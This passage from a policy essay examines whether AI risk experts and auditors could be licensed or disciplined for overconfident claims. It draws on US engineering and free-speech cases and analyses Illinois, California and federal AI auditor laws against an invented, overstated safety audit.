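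Sharma opens with software that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. One scientific review of 731 such models found five prognostic tools that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another review of 62 found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using some tools of this kind. Reviewers blamed basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the models. A tribunal could probably judge such errors much as Missouri's board judged the walkways. If someone tests a model on the same patients whose scans it learned from, any competent colleague can see that the result is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

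Judging claims about catastrophic risk would be much harder. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whom Sharma cites, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma sees this as a reason to create the profession, which would then have to write them. She argues that the standards need only set a minimum at first, and that even doctors do not always know why a drug works. Her model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual. But psychiatrists already had such a manual when Grigson was telling juries that he was 100% certain. It helped them agree on diagnoses, but they could not use it to determine how confidently to predict a murder.

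Speed is a problem for this model too. Thousands of experts spent six years on one edition of the manual, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about two months apart. Sharma is probably right that engineers could revise their own rules faster than a legislature could. A rule requiring engineers to record what they tested and what they left out would also last longer than one naming particular tests.

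Sharma and the ACM task force agree that licensing would expose software engineers to malpractice suits, which American courts have generally rejected because software engineering is not a licensed profession. Sharma welcomes this because injured people could recover money and courts would judge engineers by their profession's customary standard rather than in hindsight. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would decide what good engineering was. The customary standard would also excuse overstatement wherever most of a field overstates, as the FBI's hair examiners did.

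Opponents of licensing also worry that it keeps competent people out. Sharma accepts part of this criticism, noting that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. To stop AI engineers from using the board to limit competition, she suggests giving non-practising members as many seats as practising ones and having a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. She also argues that licensing individuals would favour newcomers more than licensing companies would, because engineers could take their credentials to a start-up. Whether it favours newcomers depends on the entry requirements. Knight and Leveson pointed out that many competent software engineers had no computer science degree, and a compulsory degree would exclude people like them.

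A licence would plausibly protect engineers from their employers, but this hasn't been tested for AI. An employer who needs only one signature can look for the engineer most willing to give it, as Texas prosecutors looked for willing psychiatrists.

Fordham University reports that David Evan Harris, a policy adviser whom Sharma thanks in the article, mentioned her proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a milder measure, a "Hinton Oath" that AI engineers would recite as new doctors do. An oath might influence how engineers see their work, but without a body to enforce it, they would face no penalty for breaking it.

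Pete Warden, a software engineer, wants voluntary accreditation, perhaps run by ACM, that people could advertise as a mark of excellence. *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (Warden, 2026) suggests testing rules first in sectors that are already strongly regulated, such as health and transport. Warden also wants every software project to have a single owner who can veto decisions that affect safety. This is close to the engineer's seal without the licence, and an AI developer could adopt it now by having one named employee sign each risk report. But only the employer could penalise that person for a careless signature, and the employer may have wanted the reassuring conclusion.

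## Discipline for public statements: an Oregon engineer, Covid doctors and the US courts

If a named employee signed a risk report, a disciplinary body would have a definite statement to judge. But most claims about AI risk reach the public through interviews, essays and social media posts, with no client and no signature. In the United States, a state board that punishes such claims has to contend with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power over speech but mostly does not bind private associations.

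### Mats Järlström and the yellow light

In 2013 Mats Järlström's wife received a ticket from a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon. Järlström had a Swedish degree in electrical engineering and ran a business that designed and tested audio products, but he had no American engineering licence. He looked up the formula traffic engineers use to set the length of a yellow light and decided it was incomplete.

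The standard formula is meant for a driver who is just too close to stop comfortably when the light turns yellow. On a level road it is

yellow time = t + v/(2a)

where t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed of approach and a is the rate of braking. This gives the driver exactly enough time to reach the intersection at a steady speed. But a driver who means to turn has to slow down first, so covering the same distance takes longer. If u is the speed at which the driver enters the turn, Järlström's version is

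yellow time = t + (v − u)/a + u/(2a)

The middle term is the time spent braking from v to u, and the last is the time spent covering the remaining distance at u. For a driver who doesn't slow down, u equals v and the two formulas agree. At 30 miles an hour, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 10 feet per second per second, the standard formula gives 3.2 seconds. A driver who slows to 12 miles an hour for the turn needs about 4.5 seconds.

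In September 2014 Järlström emailed Oregon's engineering board to ask it to investigate how Beaverton was using the formula. The board replied that it had no authority over the city's traffic lights and warned him not to practise engineering without a licence. He then sent his calculations to a local television station, the programme *60 Minutes*, the county sheriff and one of the formula's creators.

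The Oregon State Board of Examiners for Engineering and Land Surveying's *Final Order by Default* (2017) explains why the board fined Järlström $500. Oregon law defined engineering to include applying special mathematical and scientific knowledge to "creative work" such as investigation or evaluation, in connection with public equipment. Because traffic lights are public equipment, the board reasoned that Järlström had practised engineering by "reviewing, critiquing, and altering" the formula and sending the result to members of the public. It counted his later emails as further violations and penalised him for calling himself an "excellent" engineer. According to *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit* (Wilson, 2019), an account from the law firm that represented him, he faced up to a year in jail if he continued.

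The board never found that the engineer's mathematics was wrong. Its case against him, like the Goldwater rule, depended on who was speaking, regardless of whether the claim was sound.

Järlström sued in 2017. The board refunded the fine and conceded that it had violated his rights, so the judge did not have to decide that point. In *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al*, Magistrate Judge Stacie Beckerman (2018) ruled that Oregon could not reserve the word "engineer" for people with licences, although it could still reserve "professional engineer". But she refused to strike down the ban on unlicensed practice. Järlström's lawyers had pointed to two other people whom the board had punished for criticising public projects, but Beckerman answered that clients had engaged those two to provide professional analysis, whereas Järlström had worked on his own behalf.

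The order protecting Järlström has a similar limit. As NSPE pointed out, it does not cover what he says under a contract with a body that sets traffic-light timing, unless a licensed engineer reviews the work and takes responsibility for it. In a notice to its licence holders, *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (2019), the board stressed that the court had left the state's law on practising engineering intact. The board also promised to stop pursuing people merely for calling themselves engineers.

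In February 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers, whose formula Järlström had criticised, voted to recommend his version, according to the Institute for Justice's *Oregon Engineer Makes History With New Traffic Light Timing Formula* (2020). In 2015 he had predicted that his formula would have "worldwide impact". A tribunal could easily have called that prediction overconfident, since he tested audio equipment for a living. One success doesn't show that outsiders are usually right, and the Institute for Justice, a law firm that brings test cases, will naturally publicise clients who turn out to be right. But the board's rule would have silenced him whether or not his formula was sound.

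### Wayne Nutt's report

In June 2018, six months before the Oregon ruling, the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post notices, including one telling patients that the state paid for abortions. California argued that "professional speech" deserved less protection than other speech. The Court disagreed, but said the government has more freedom in two situations. It can require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about the services they sell. It can also regulate professional conduct even if that incidentally affects speech, as when it requires surgeons to explain the risks of an operation before they perform it.

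Judges have since disagreed about whether writing a technical report is conduct or speech. Wayne Nutt worked as a chemical engineer in North Carolina from 1967 to 2013 without a licence, because the state's industrial exemption covered him. After he retired, homeowners whose neighbourhood had flooded during Hurricane Florence asked him to be an expert witness in a lawsuit over the design of the neighbourhood's drainage system. He calculated how much water one pipe could carry when partly blocked, and wrote a report.

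An expert for the other side complained to the state's engineering board. The board told Nutt that it had enough evidence to support a charge of practising engineering without a licence, which is a crime in North Carolina. It told him to stop producing engineering reports and giving opinions to a "reasonable degree of engineering certainty". As in the case of the neurosurgeon Donald Austin, the complaint came from someone with a stake in the dispute. The homeowners' other expert, a licensed stormwater engineer, had found the report useful.

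After Nutt sued, the board conceded that he could testify but argued that his report was different because investigating and calculating were conduct rather than speech. In *Nutt v. Ritter* (2023), Chief Judge Richard Myers of the federal court for eastern North Carolina rejected the distinction. He reasoned that courts do not separate the act of writing from the essay it produces, and that Nutt's calculations were part of creating his report.

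Strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws restricting speech, requires the government to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few restrictions pass. Myers thought this test should apply, but found that the board failed even an easier one, intermediate scrutiny, because it had no evidence that anyone had seriously tried a less restrictive approach before banning reports like Nutt's. North Carolina already had the most obvious alternative, a rule that only licensed engineers could put an official stamp on their reports. The board's own expert had said that the public would probably rely on the stamp as a sign of competence.

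The board reasonably replied that reserving the stamp would not prevent a chemical engineer from giving bad advice about stormwater. Myers accepted that the two sides genuinely disagreed about Nutt's competence, but he didn't have to resolve that dispute.

The board let the appeal deadline pass in January 2024, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory for North Carolina Engineer in First Amendment Case* (2024), so the decision stands, but it does not bind other courts. Earlier in 2023, another judge in the same district had upheld the board's power to stop an unlicensed drone company from making survey maps. An appeals court agreed in 2024, reasoning that the rule governed who could work as a surveyor. The Supreme Court has since returned to the subject, in 2026, so the appeals court's ruling may no longer be a reliable guide.

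### California's law on Covid misinformation

Oregon and North Carolina pursued people without licences, but in September 2022 California enacted a law for licensed doctors, which made it unprofessional conduct to spread misinformation about Covid-19. The law defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". A doctor who broke it could lose the right to practise.

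The law covered only what doctors told patients under their care as treatment or advice, so a doctor could make the same claims on television without breaking it.

Two federal judges soon disagreed about whether to suspend the law. In December 2022 Fred Slaughter refused to, treating it as a regulation of medical practice. In January 2023 William Shubb blocked the state from enforcing it against the doctors and groups who had sued in his court. He ruled mainly on grounds of vagueness rather than free speech, because the law did not specify whose agreement made a consensus, or how a doctor could identify one on a disease that scientists were still learning about. The legislature repealed the law later that year, effective January 2024, before an appeals court had ruled on it.

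A similar law about AI would be even vaguer. In the forecasting tournament, the median expert and the median superforecaster differed eightfold on the chance that AI would cause human extinction, so a board would have no consensus to enforce. The Covid law also did not address calibration. Under it, a board could have disciplined a doctor for cautiously doubting the accepted view, but not for repeating that view with absurd certainty.

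### Chiles v. Salazar

In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a law that, like California's, restricted what licensed professionals told their own clients. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats people only by talking to them. The state's 2019 law prohibited counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a client's "identity exploration" or gender transition. Counsellors who broke it could be fined, put on probation or lose their licence.

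The lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. The decision did not affect Colorado's power to ban physical treatments, which Chiles had not challenged.

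Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it "treatment". A law may restrict speech incidentally if the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or if the law has nothing to do with the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. Neither condition was met here, because Chiles only spoke and Colorado objected to what she said.

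Colorado also argued that states had always been able to punish substandard care. Gorsuch replied that licensing laws had traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not the opinions its members could hold. He said malpractice suits were different too, because the patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. He added that professional consensus can be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association once classified homosexuality as a disorder, and on Colorado's reasoning a state could then have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

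Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought the state was regulating a medical treatment that the profession considered ineffective and harmful, and that happened to consist of words. But she stressed that Chiles remained free to promote the therapy in public and to criticise the ban. Even her approach would therefore do little to help a board discipline experts for what they say on television.

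Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, is the most useful opinion for anyone drafting a rule against overconfidence. Kagan wrote that a law restricting what health professionals say, without favouring one side of a debate, would raise "a different and more difficult question", which the Court left open. A rule that forbade experts to claim more certainty than their evidence supports would be neutral on paper, because it would apply equally to alarming and reassuring claims, but it would be harder to enforce neutrally. A board whose members thought AI risk was low would tend to see every high estimate as unsupported. A rule that required experts to disclose their past forecasts or their tests' error rates would leave the board much less room to take sides.

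### Why a private board could act

The First Amendment did not stop Yale from ending Bandy Lee's appointment, and it does not bind the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) either, because ABIM is a private nonprofit that certifies specialists.

In August 2024 ABIM revoked the certificates of Pierre Kory and Paul Marik. According to The Hospitalist, both had been certified in internal medicine and critical care, and Kory also in lung disease. In March 2020 they had founded the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance (FLCCC), which became known for promoting ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for Covid. In December 2020 Kory told a Senate committee that people who took the drug would not get sick. Large randomised trials in 2022 found that it did not meaningfully help outpatients.

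Medical Brief's *US doctors lose licences over Covid misinformation* reported that ABIM declined to give its reasons in public. Its headline is wrong, because only a state can take away a medical licence. The doctors' own group, the FLCCC Alliance, maintained in *American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Punishes Doctors* (2024) that ABIM had punished them for advocating early treatment and debating vaccine safety, and called the decision a threat to scientific debate. The group dated the first disciplinary notice to May 2022, so the process took more than two years.

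ABIM's silence about its reasons makes the case a poor precedent. Kory's claim to the Senate looks clearly overconfident, but outsiders can't tell whether ABIM objected to that certainty, to particular false statements or to the doctors' views in general. By contrast, the Texas Forensic Science Commission publishes its findings, so other analysts can learn where the limits are.

Losing a certificate does not stop a doctor from practising or speaking, but many hospitals and insurers expect one. ABIM's power therefore depends on the market, as did the power of the neurosurgeons' association over Austin. Private bodies still have to honour their contracts and follow fair procedures. If a state made a private body's certificate compulsory, or told it whom to punish, a court might treat its decisions as the government's and apply the First Amendment to them. An association of AI experts might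 then have to choose between the power to stop people from working and the freedom to discipline them for public statements.

### Three speakers on AI risk

No American court appears to have ruled on professional discipline for a claim about AI risk, so the answers below are inferences from these cases. The answer about the evaluator is much less certain than the other two.

A state board almost certainly could not punish a researcher for telling a television interviewer that AI has a 90% chance of causing human extinction by 2040. Like Järlström, the researcher would be speaking to the public on their own behalf about a matter of public concern. Requiring AI researchers to hold licences would not change this, because licensed professionals keep their right to speak. A researcher who said the risk was zero would have the same protection. The state could punish fraud, but fraud requires a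 lie, and an overconfident expert usually believes the claim. It could probably also punish someone who falsely claimed to hold a licence. A private society could expel the researcher in either case, if its rules allowed it.

An evaluator whom a developer pays to test a model and report on its dangers is closer to the two people in Oregon whom clients had hired. On Beckerman's reasoning, a state could require a licence for that work and discipline the evaluator for doing it badly. On Myers's reasoning, the report is speech, and the state would first have to consider a milder measure. *Chiles* strengthens the evaluator's position because Chiles also spoke to paying clients, but the law in that case favoured one viewpoint.

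A state would probably be safest letting anyone write such reports and reserving a title, such as "licensed AI evaluator", for people who accept a board's rules. It could also require evaluators to disclose plain facts, such as which version of the model they tested. Punishing an evaluator for writing "very unlikely" where the board would have written "unlikely" would be much riskier. A client who suffered a loss because of a careless report might be able to sue without a board acting.

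The state is in its strongest legal position when **an auditor signs a report that the law requires a developer to obtain**. The signature has a legal effect, as an engineer's seal does, and the state can decide whose signature counts. It could remove an auditor who signed without doing the required tests or who misreported the results. It could probably also require the auditor to state a confidence level and explain the basis for it.

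The state would have a weaker case if it removed an auditor for reaching a conclusion officials disliked. It would also have to treat the report separately from the auditor's other statements. For example, an auditor might sign a careful report that a model meets the legal standard, then tell a television interviewer that the same company will probably kill everyone. The board could investigate whether the report was honest, and might use the interview as evidence that the auditor had not believed it, but it probably could not punish the auditor for the interview itself.

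## US laws and bills on AI auditors

States have the strongest legal authority to discipline auditors who sign reports that the law requires, and AI auditors will soon be signing such reports. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In September California enacted two laws on AI auditors, one creating a compulsory register and the other a voluntary mark of expertise. Members of Congress have proposed licensing AI auditors. None of these measures mentions calibration, so their effect on an overconfident auditor depends on how broadly their more general clauses apply.

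### An invented report

Suppose a developer hires an auditing firm to check whether a new model's safeguards work as the developer promised in its published safety plan. Two of the firm's staff spend three days trying to make the model help with a chemical weapon. They make 200 attempts, all in English, and all fail. The firm reports that the safeguards work as promised and that the model is "safe". Its staff believe this, the firm has no stake in the developer, and it reports the number of attempts correctly. The report doesn't mention other languages or long conversations because nobody at the firm thought to test them.

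The evidence is weak because, even if 1.5% of such attempts succeeded, a run of 200 failures would still happen about one time in 20. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by real attackers would produce about 150 successes. The firm's fault is honest overstatement, perhaps with some incompetence.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with this part of the act. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously.

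The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor doesn't have to pass an exam, join a register or get anyone's approval. In practice the developer decides whether an auditor is competent, though the state's attorney general may later disagree.

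The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

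That signature resembles an engineer's seal, but Missouri's board could revoke the licences of the engineers responsible for the Hyatt walkways, whereas an Illinois lead auditor needs no licence. The act also creates no board to hear complaints about auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the act, and that the developer pays the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

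So no clause applies directly to the invented firm. The attorney general could perhaps argue that three days' work by two people was not an audit "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and that the developer had therefore failed to get the audit it needed. This would punish the developer for the auditor's mistake, and it would be hard to prove while AI auditing has few agreed standards. The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, like California's law, exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that repeated the word "safe" on its website could reply that it had reasonably trusted an independent auditor.

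The law may still discourage overstatement by giving auditors a narrow question. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can check this compliance from records without judging whether the model is dangerous. But a company that followed a weak plan perfectly could receive a clean report, and many readers would take that to mean the model was safe.

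Anyone checking the auditor's reasoning would also struggle to see the evidence. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it can remove trade secrets and material whose release could harm security. Even state officials who ask for the report may receive this redacted version. The Texas forensic commission had both versions of the Dallas analyst's chart, but an Illinois official might have only the auditor's conclusion and part of the argument for it.

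### California's register

From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and follow them, so the invented audit would probably count. A forecaster certainly wouldn't need to register, and an evaluator who only measures what a model can do probably wouldn't either.

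Nobody in California has to hire the auditors on the register. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), noted that the state had not yet enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, and neither September law added one.

The register works partly like a licence, because unregistered people can't do the work, but it has no entry test. Applicants supply their contact details, the California laws they audit under, any certifications they hold and a description of their services. They must also submit an operating procedure that explains the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. For example, an auditor who advertises a test as 99% accurate will have to explain where the figure came from. This requirement is useful because the agency will publish the answers, apart from trade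 secrets. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence duties in California's AB 1405 are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not audit systems that it designed or ran for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the client that involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client until it ends. An earlier version would have extended this ban for a year after the audit, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), but the final text allows auditors to seek such jobs as soon as the audit is over.

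Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the auditor may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency may then investigate. Any violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation or contest the removal. The statute lists no lighter penalty, such as the reprimand Texas gave its Houston toxicologist, so the agency may hesitate to remove an auditor over one overstated word.

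One clause of AB 1405 does apply to the invented report. It requires auditors to describe an audit's limitations, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any "material gaps in the evidence". The firm broke this rule by never mentioning other languages or long conversations, even if its staff were sincere. The agency wouldn't have to decide whether the model was safe or how confident the firm should have been. The same approach worked against Donald Austin, who had not asked his fellow neurosurgeons what they believed.

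But the firm could easily correct the violation by adding a paragraph about the untested languages and conversations. It could then leave the word "safe" on the first page and stay on the register. If the paragraph had been there from the start, this clause would not have applied. The agency could then try the duty to assign people with the necessary skills, or the duty to follow widely recognised industry standards. The second applies only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

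The agency could close much of this gap itself, because registered auditors must obey any further standards of competence or professional conduct it adopts. It has until 2029 to write a rule requiring auditors to state how confident they are in each main conclusion and what result would change their minds. Such a rule would also be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a ban on particular words.

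The 2025 version explicitly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, but the final text does not. The omission is odd, although a lie would presumably still breach the duty to exercise impartial judgement. The prohibition wouldn't have covered the invented firm anyway, because the firm didn't know that its claim was too strong.

### The separate route for accountants

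Accountants licensed in California must register too, but they can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy. The board then investigates under its existing procedures and tells the agency what it found and did.

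This route may work better against the invented report than the ordinary one. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which the law names, requires members to obtain enough relevant data to give their conclusions a reasonable basis. An accountant who called a model "safe" after 200 attempts could break that rule even with a full list of limitations, because the rule concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The accountant would also have more to lose, since the rest of their work depends on a licence that the board controls.

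The board would still have to decide how many attempts were enough. Because it regulates accountants, not AI researchers, it would probably need outside experts, who might disagree. It is also somewhat unfair that two firms could write identical reports but answer to different bodies, under different rules, because only one employed accountants.

### Which grounds for suspension survived

California's other new law covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as competent to assess AI. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The bill changed considerably between the July committee hearing and its enactment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text.

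| | Committee version, July 2026 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor could lose | Registration | IVO designation |
| Who writes the procedures | A new seven-member commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| "Material misrepresentations" | In audit reports and required disclosures | Also in the application to become an IVO |
| Conduct casting doubt on "integrity, objectivity, or competence" | Included | Included |
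| Ignoring standards, conflicts of interest, poor records | Included | Included |
| Lapses in cybersecurity | Not included | Included |

The enacted law keeps both of the quoted grounds but applies them to designation, which matters much less than registration. A firm that lost its registration under the July version would have lost the right to do covered audits, while a firm that loses its designation under the enacted law can keep auditing if it stays on the register. The agency also has to "consider" these grounds when it writes the procedures, so nobody yet knows how serious the conduct must be.

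If the invented firm were an IVO, the ground about competence would fit best, because it doesn't require a lie. "Material misrepresentations" might also fit, because the law doesn't say they must be deliberate. The firm would answer that "safe" was its opinion. But under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, even a sincere opinion can mislead by omission, and the firm left out what it had not tested. *Omnicare* is a securities case, so a court would not have to apply it here, but the argument is reasonable.

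A careless firm can avoid all this by not applying. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and the law does not require any developer to use an IVO. An early version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to use one by creating a presumption, in lawsuits over harm, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. In the enacted version, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

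The July version would also have required the commission to write two standards for AI systems, a minimum standard based on state law and a more demanding one. The second would have covered whether a system's level of risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the severity of the possible harm. A tribunal could have checked a claim that a system was "safe" against that standard. The enacted law requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups. This may eventually produce something similar, but the law doesn't guarantee a definition of acceptable risk.

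### What the opponents said

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 in 2025 because it thought AI auditing was too immature. It told the Senate committee that the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It preferred impact assessments, which it called more widely used and workable. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. An industry coalition that included TechNet objected to the bill's whistleblower protection, arguing that the law already protected employees and that overlapping rules would confuse them.

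Supporters answered that the field needed rules to mature. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, expected the bill to create standard practices and a profession of independent auditors. Oakland Privacy argued that people would become auditors once there was a market for audits, and that a public register would help businesses find an AI auditor if they had never hired one.

The supporters have the stronger argument about professional conduct. If AI auditors have no framework governing their conduct, that is a reason to create one, and AB 1405 is a modest start. But the Business Software Alliance was right about standards, and legislators largely conceded this when they required auditors to follow industry standards only where suitable ones exist. The ACM's Council made a similar objection in 1999 to licensing software engineers. Applicants need less to join California's register than to get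 an engineering licence, so the public is less likely to believe that the state has tested them. Some people will still take a registration number in an advertisement as a sign of quality.

### Licences in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, they and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that draft framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

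The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes much closer to professional discipline than the state laws. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptable, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. Smaller frontier developers would need only a yearly compliance audit, and their auditors would not need a licence. The terms of this audit are taken almost word for word from Illinois.

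The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan for doing assessments was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan so far that it could not do its job properly.
- It was no longer independent of the AI industry.
- Models that it had verified failed to keep risk at an acceptable level.
- Technology had made its methods obsolete.
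- It had broken its other duties under the act.

An IVO could avoid the fourth ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out.

The invented firm would be in real trouble under this bill if it were an IVO. A senior person would have had to sign a statement that the report "does not omit any material information", and the report omitted quite a lot. If the safeguards turned out to be weak, the fourth ground would apply too, because the firm had found nothing wrong with them. The Under Secretary would not need to ask what its staff had believed. (The bill separately forbids IVOs to misrepresent or omit material facts knowingly, which they had not done.)

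The fourth ground would cover only some overconfident auditors. It would not cover a firm that ran the same 200 attempts on a model with excellent safeguards, though that firm would be equally careless. Nor would it cover an auditor who wrongly declared a model dangerous. That mistake could lead to the suspension of a safe model, because an IVO that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. An IVO that wanted to protect its licence would therefore have a reason to exaggerate risks, much as the Weather Channel exaggerated small chances of rain. The developer, however, would have a reason to choose a lenient IVO, and it is hard to say which pressure would be stronger.

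Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Accountability for outcomes works well when outcomes are frequent. If every model that an IVO approved carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, the IVO would have about an even chance of approving 34 models without a catastrophe, so it could look reliable for years.

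Two less prominent clauses are probably better suited to rare risks. The first would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, so another team could repeat the invented firm's tests in other languages before anyone was hurt. The second would require an IVO to report within seven days that new information had invalidated an earlier reassurance, whereas Grigson's profession never required him to tell a court that a prediction had failed.

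The licence would matter more because the bill would make it very hard to sue an IVO. After a catastrophe, victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, a test that honest overstatement would never meet. Immunity might persuade competent people to do the work, as Foster argued for expert witnesses in Britain, but it would leave the Under Secretary as almost the only person able to penalise a careless IVO.

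The FRONTIER Act has made slow progress. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the clauses on IVOs may change.

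By December 4 it was competing with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and none of the three had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of them would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside a federal scheme. The MONITOR Act would license advanced models, which is different from licensing the people who assess them.

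Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before Illinois's requirement begins and two years before California's register becomes compulsory.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can already compel companies to hand over documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices.

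The FTC's power over deceptive practices is better suited to honest overstatement than most of the new laws are. The FTC has long treated a company's factual claim about its product as deceptive if the company has no reasonable basis for it, even if the company believes it. If the developer in the example advertised its model as "safe", the FTC could ask what evidence the developer had at the time. The developer would produce the audit, and the FTC could then examine whether 200 attempts in English were enough to justify relying on the audit.

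But the FTC polices commerce, so it is much more likely to act when a developer overstates the safety of a model it is selling than when a researcher, who usually has no product to sell, overstates the chance of extinction in an interview. The FTC also has no register from which it could remove an individual auditor, and a settlement with the developer might not stop the person who signed the report from signing others.

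## Proposals for a professional body of AI evaluators

Unlike the FTC, a professional body could stop a careless auditor from signing more reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for one. Miles Brundage is a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, three organizations that could gain work if audits became standard.

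### Four levels of assurance

Under the plan, every audit report would include one of four assurance levels. The level depends mainly on how much time and access the auditors had, and it indicates how far readers can rely on the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company hides, and abilities that only skilled testers can bring out |
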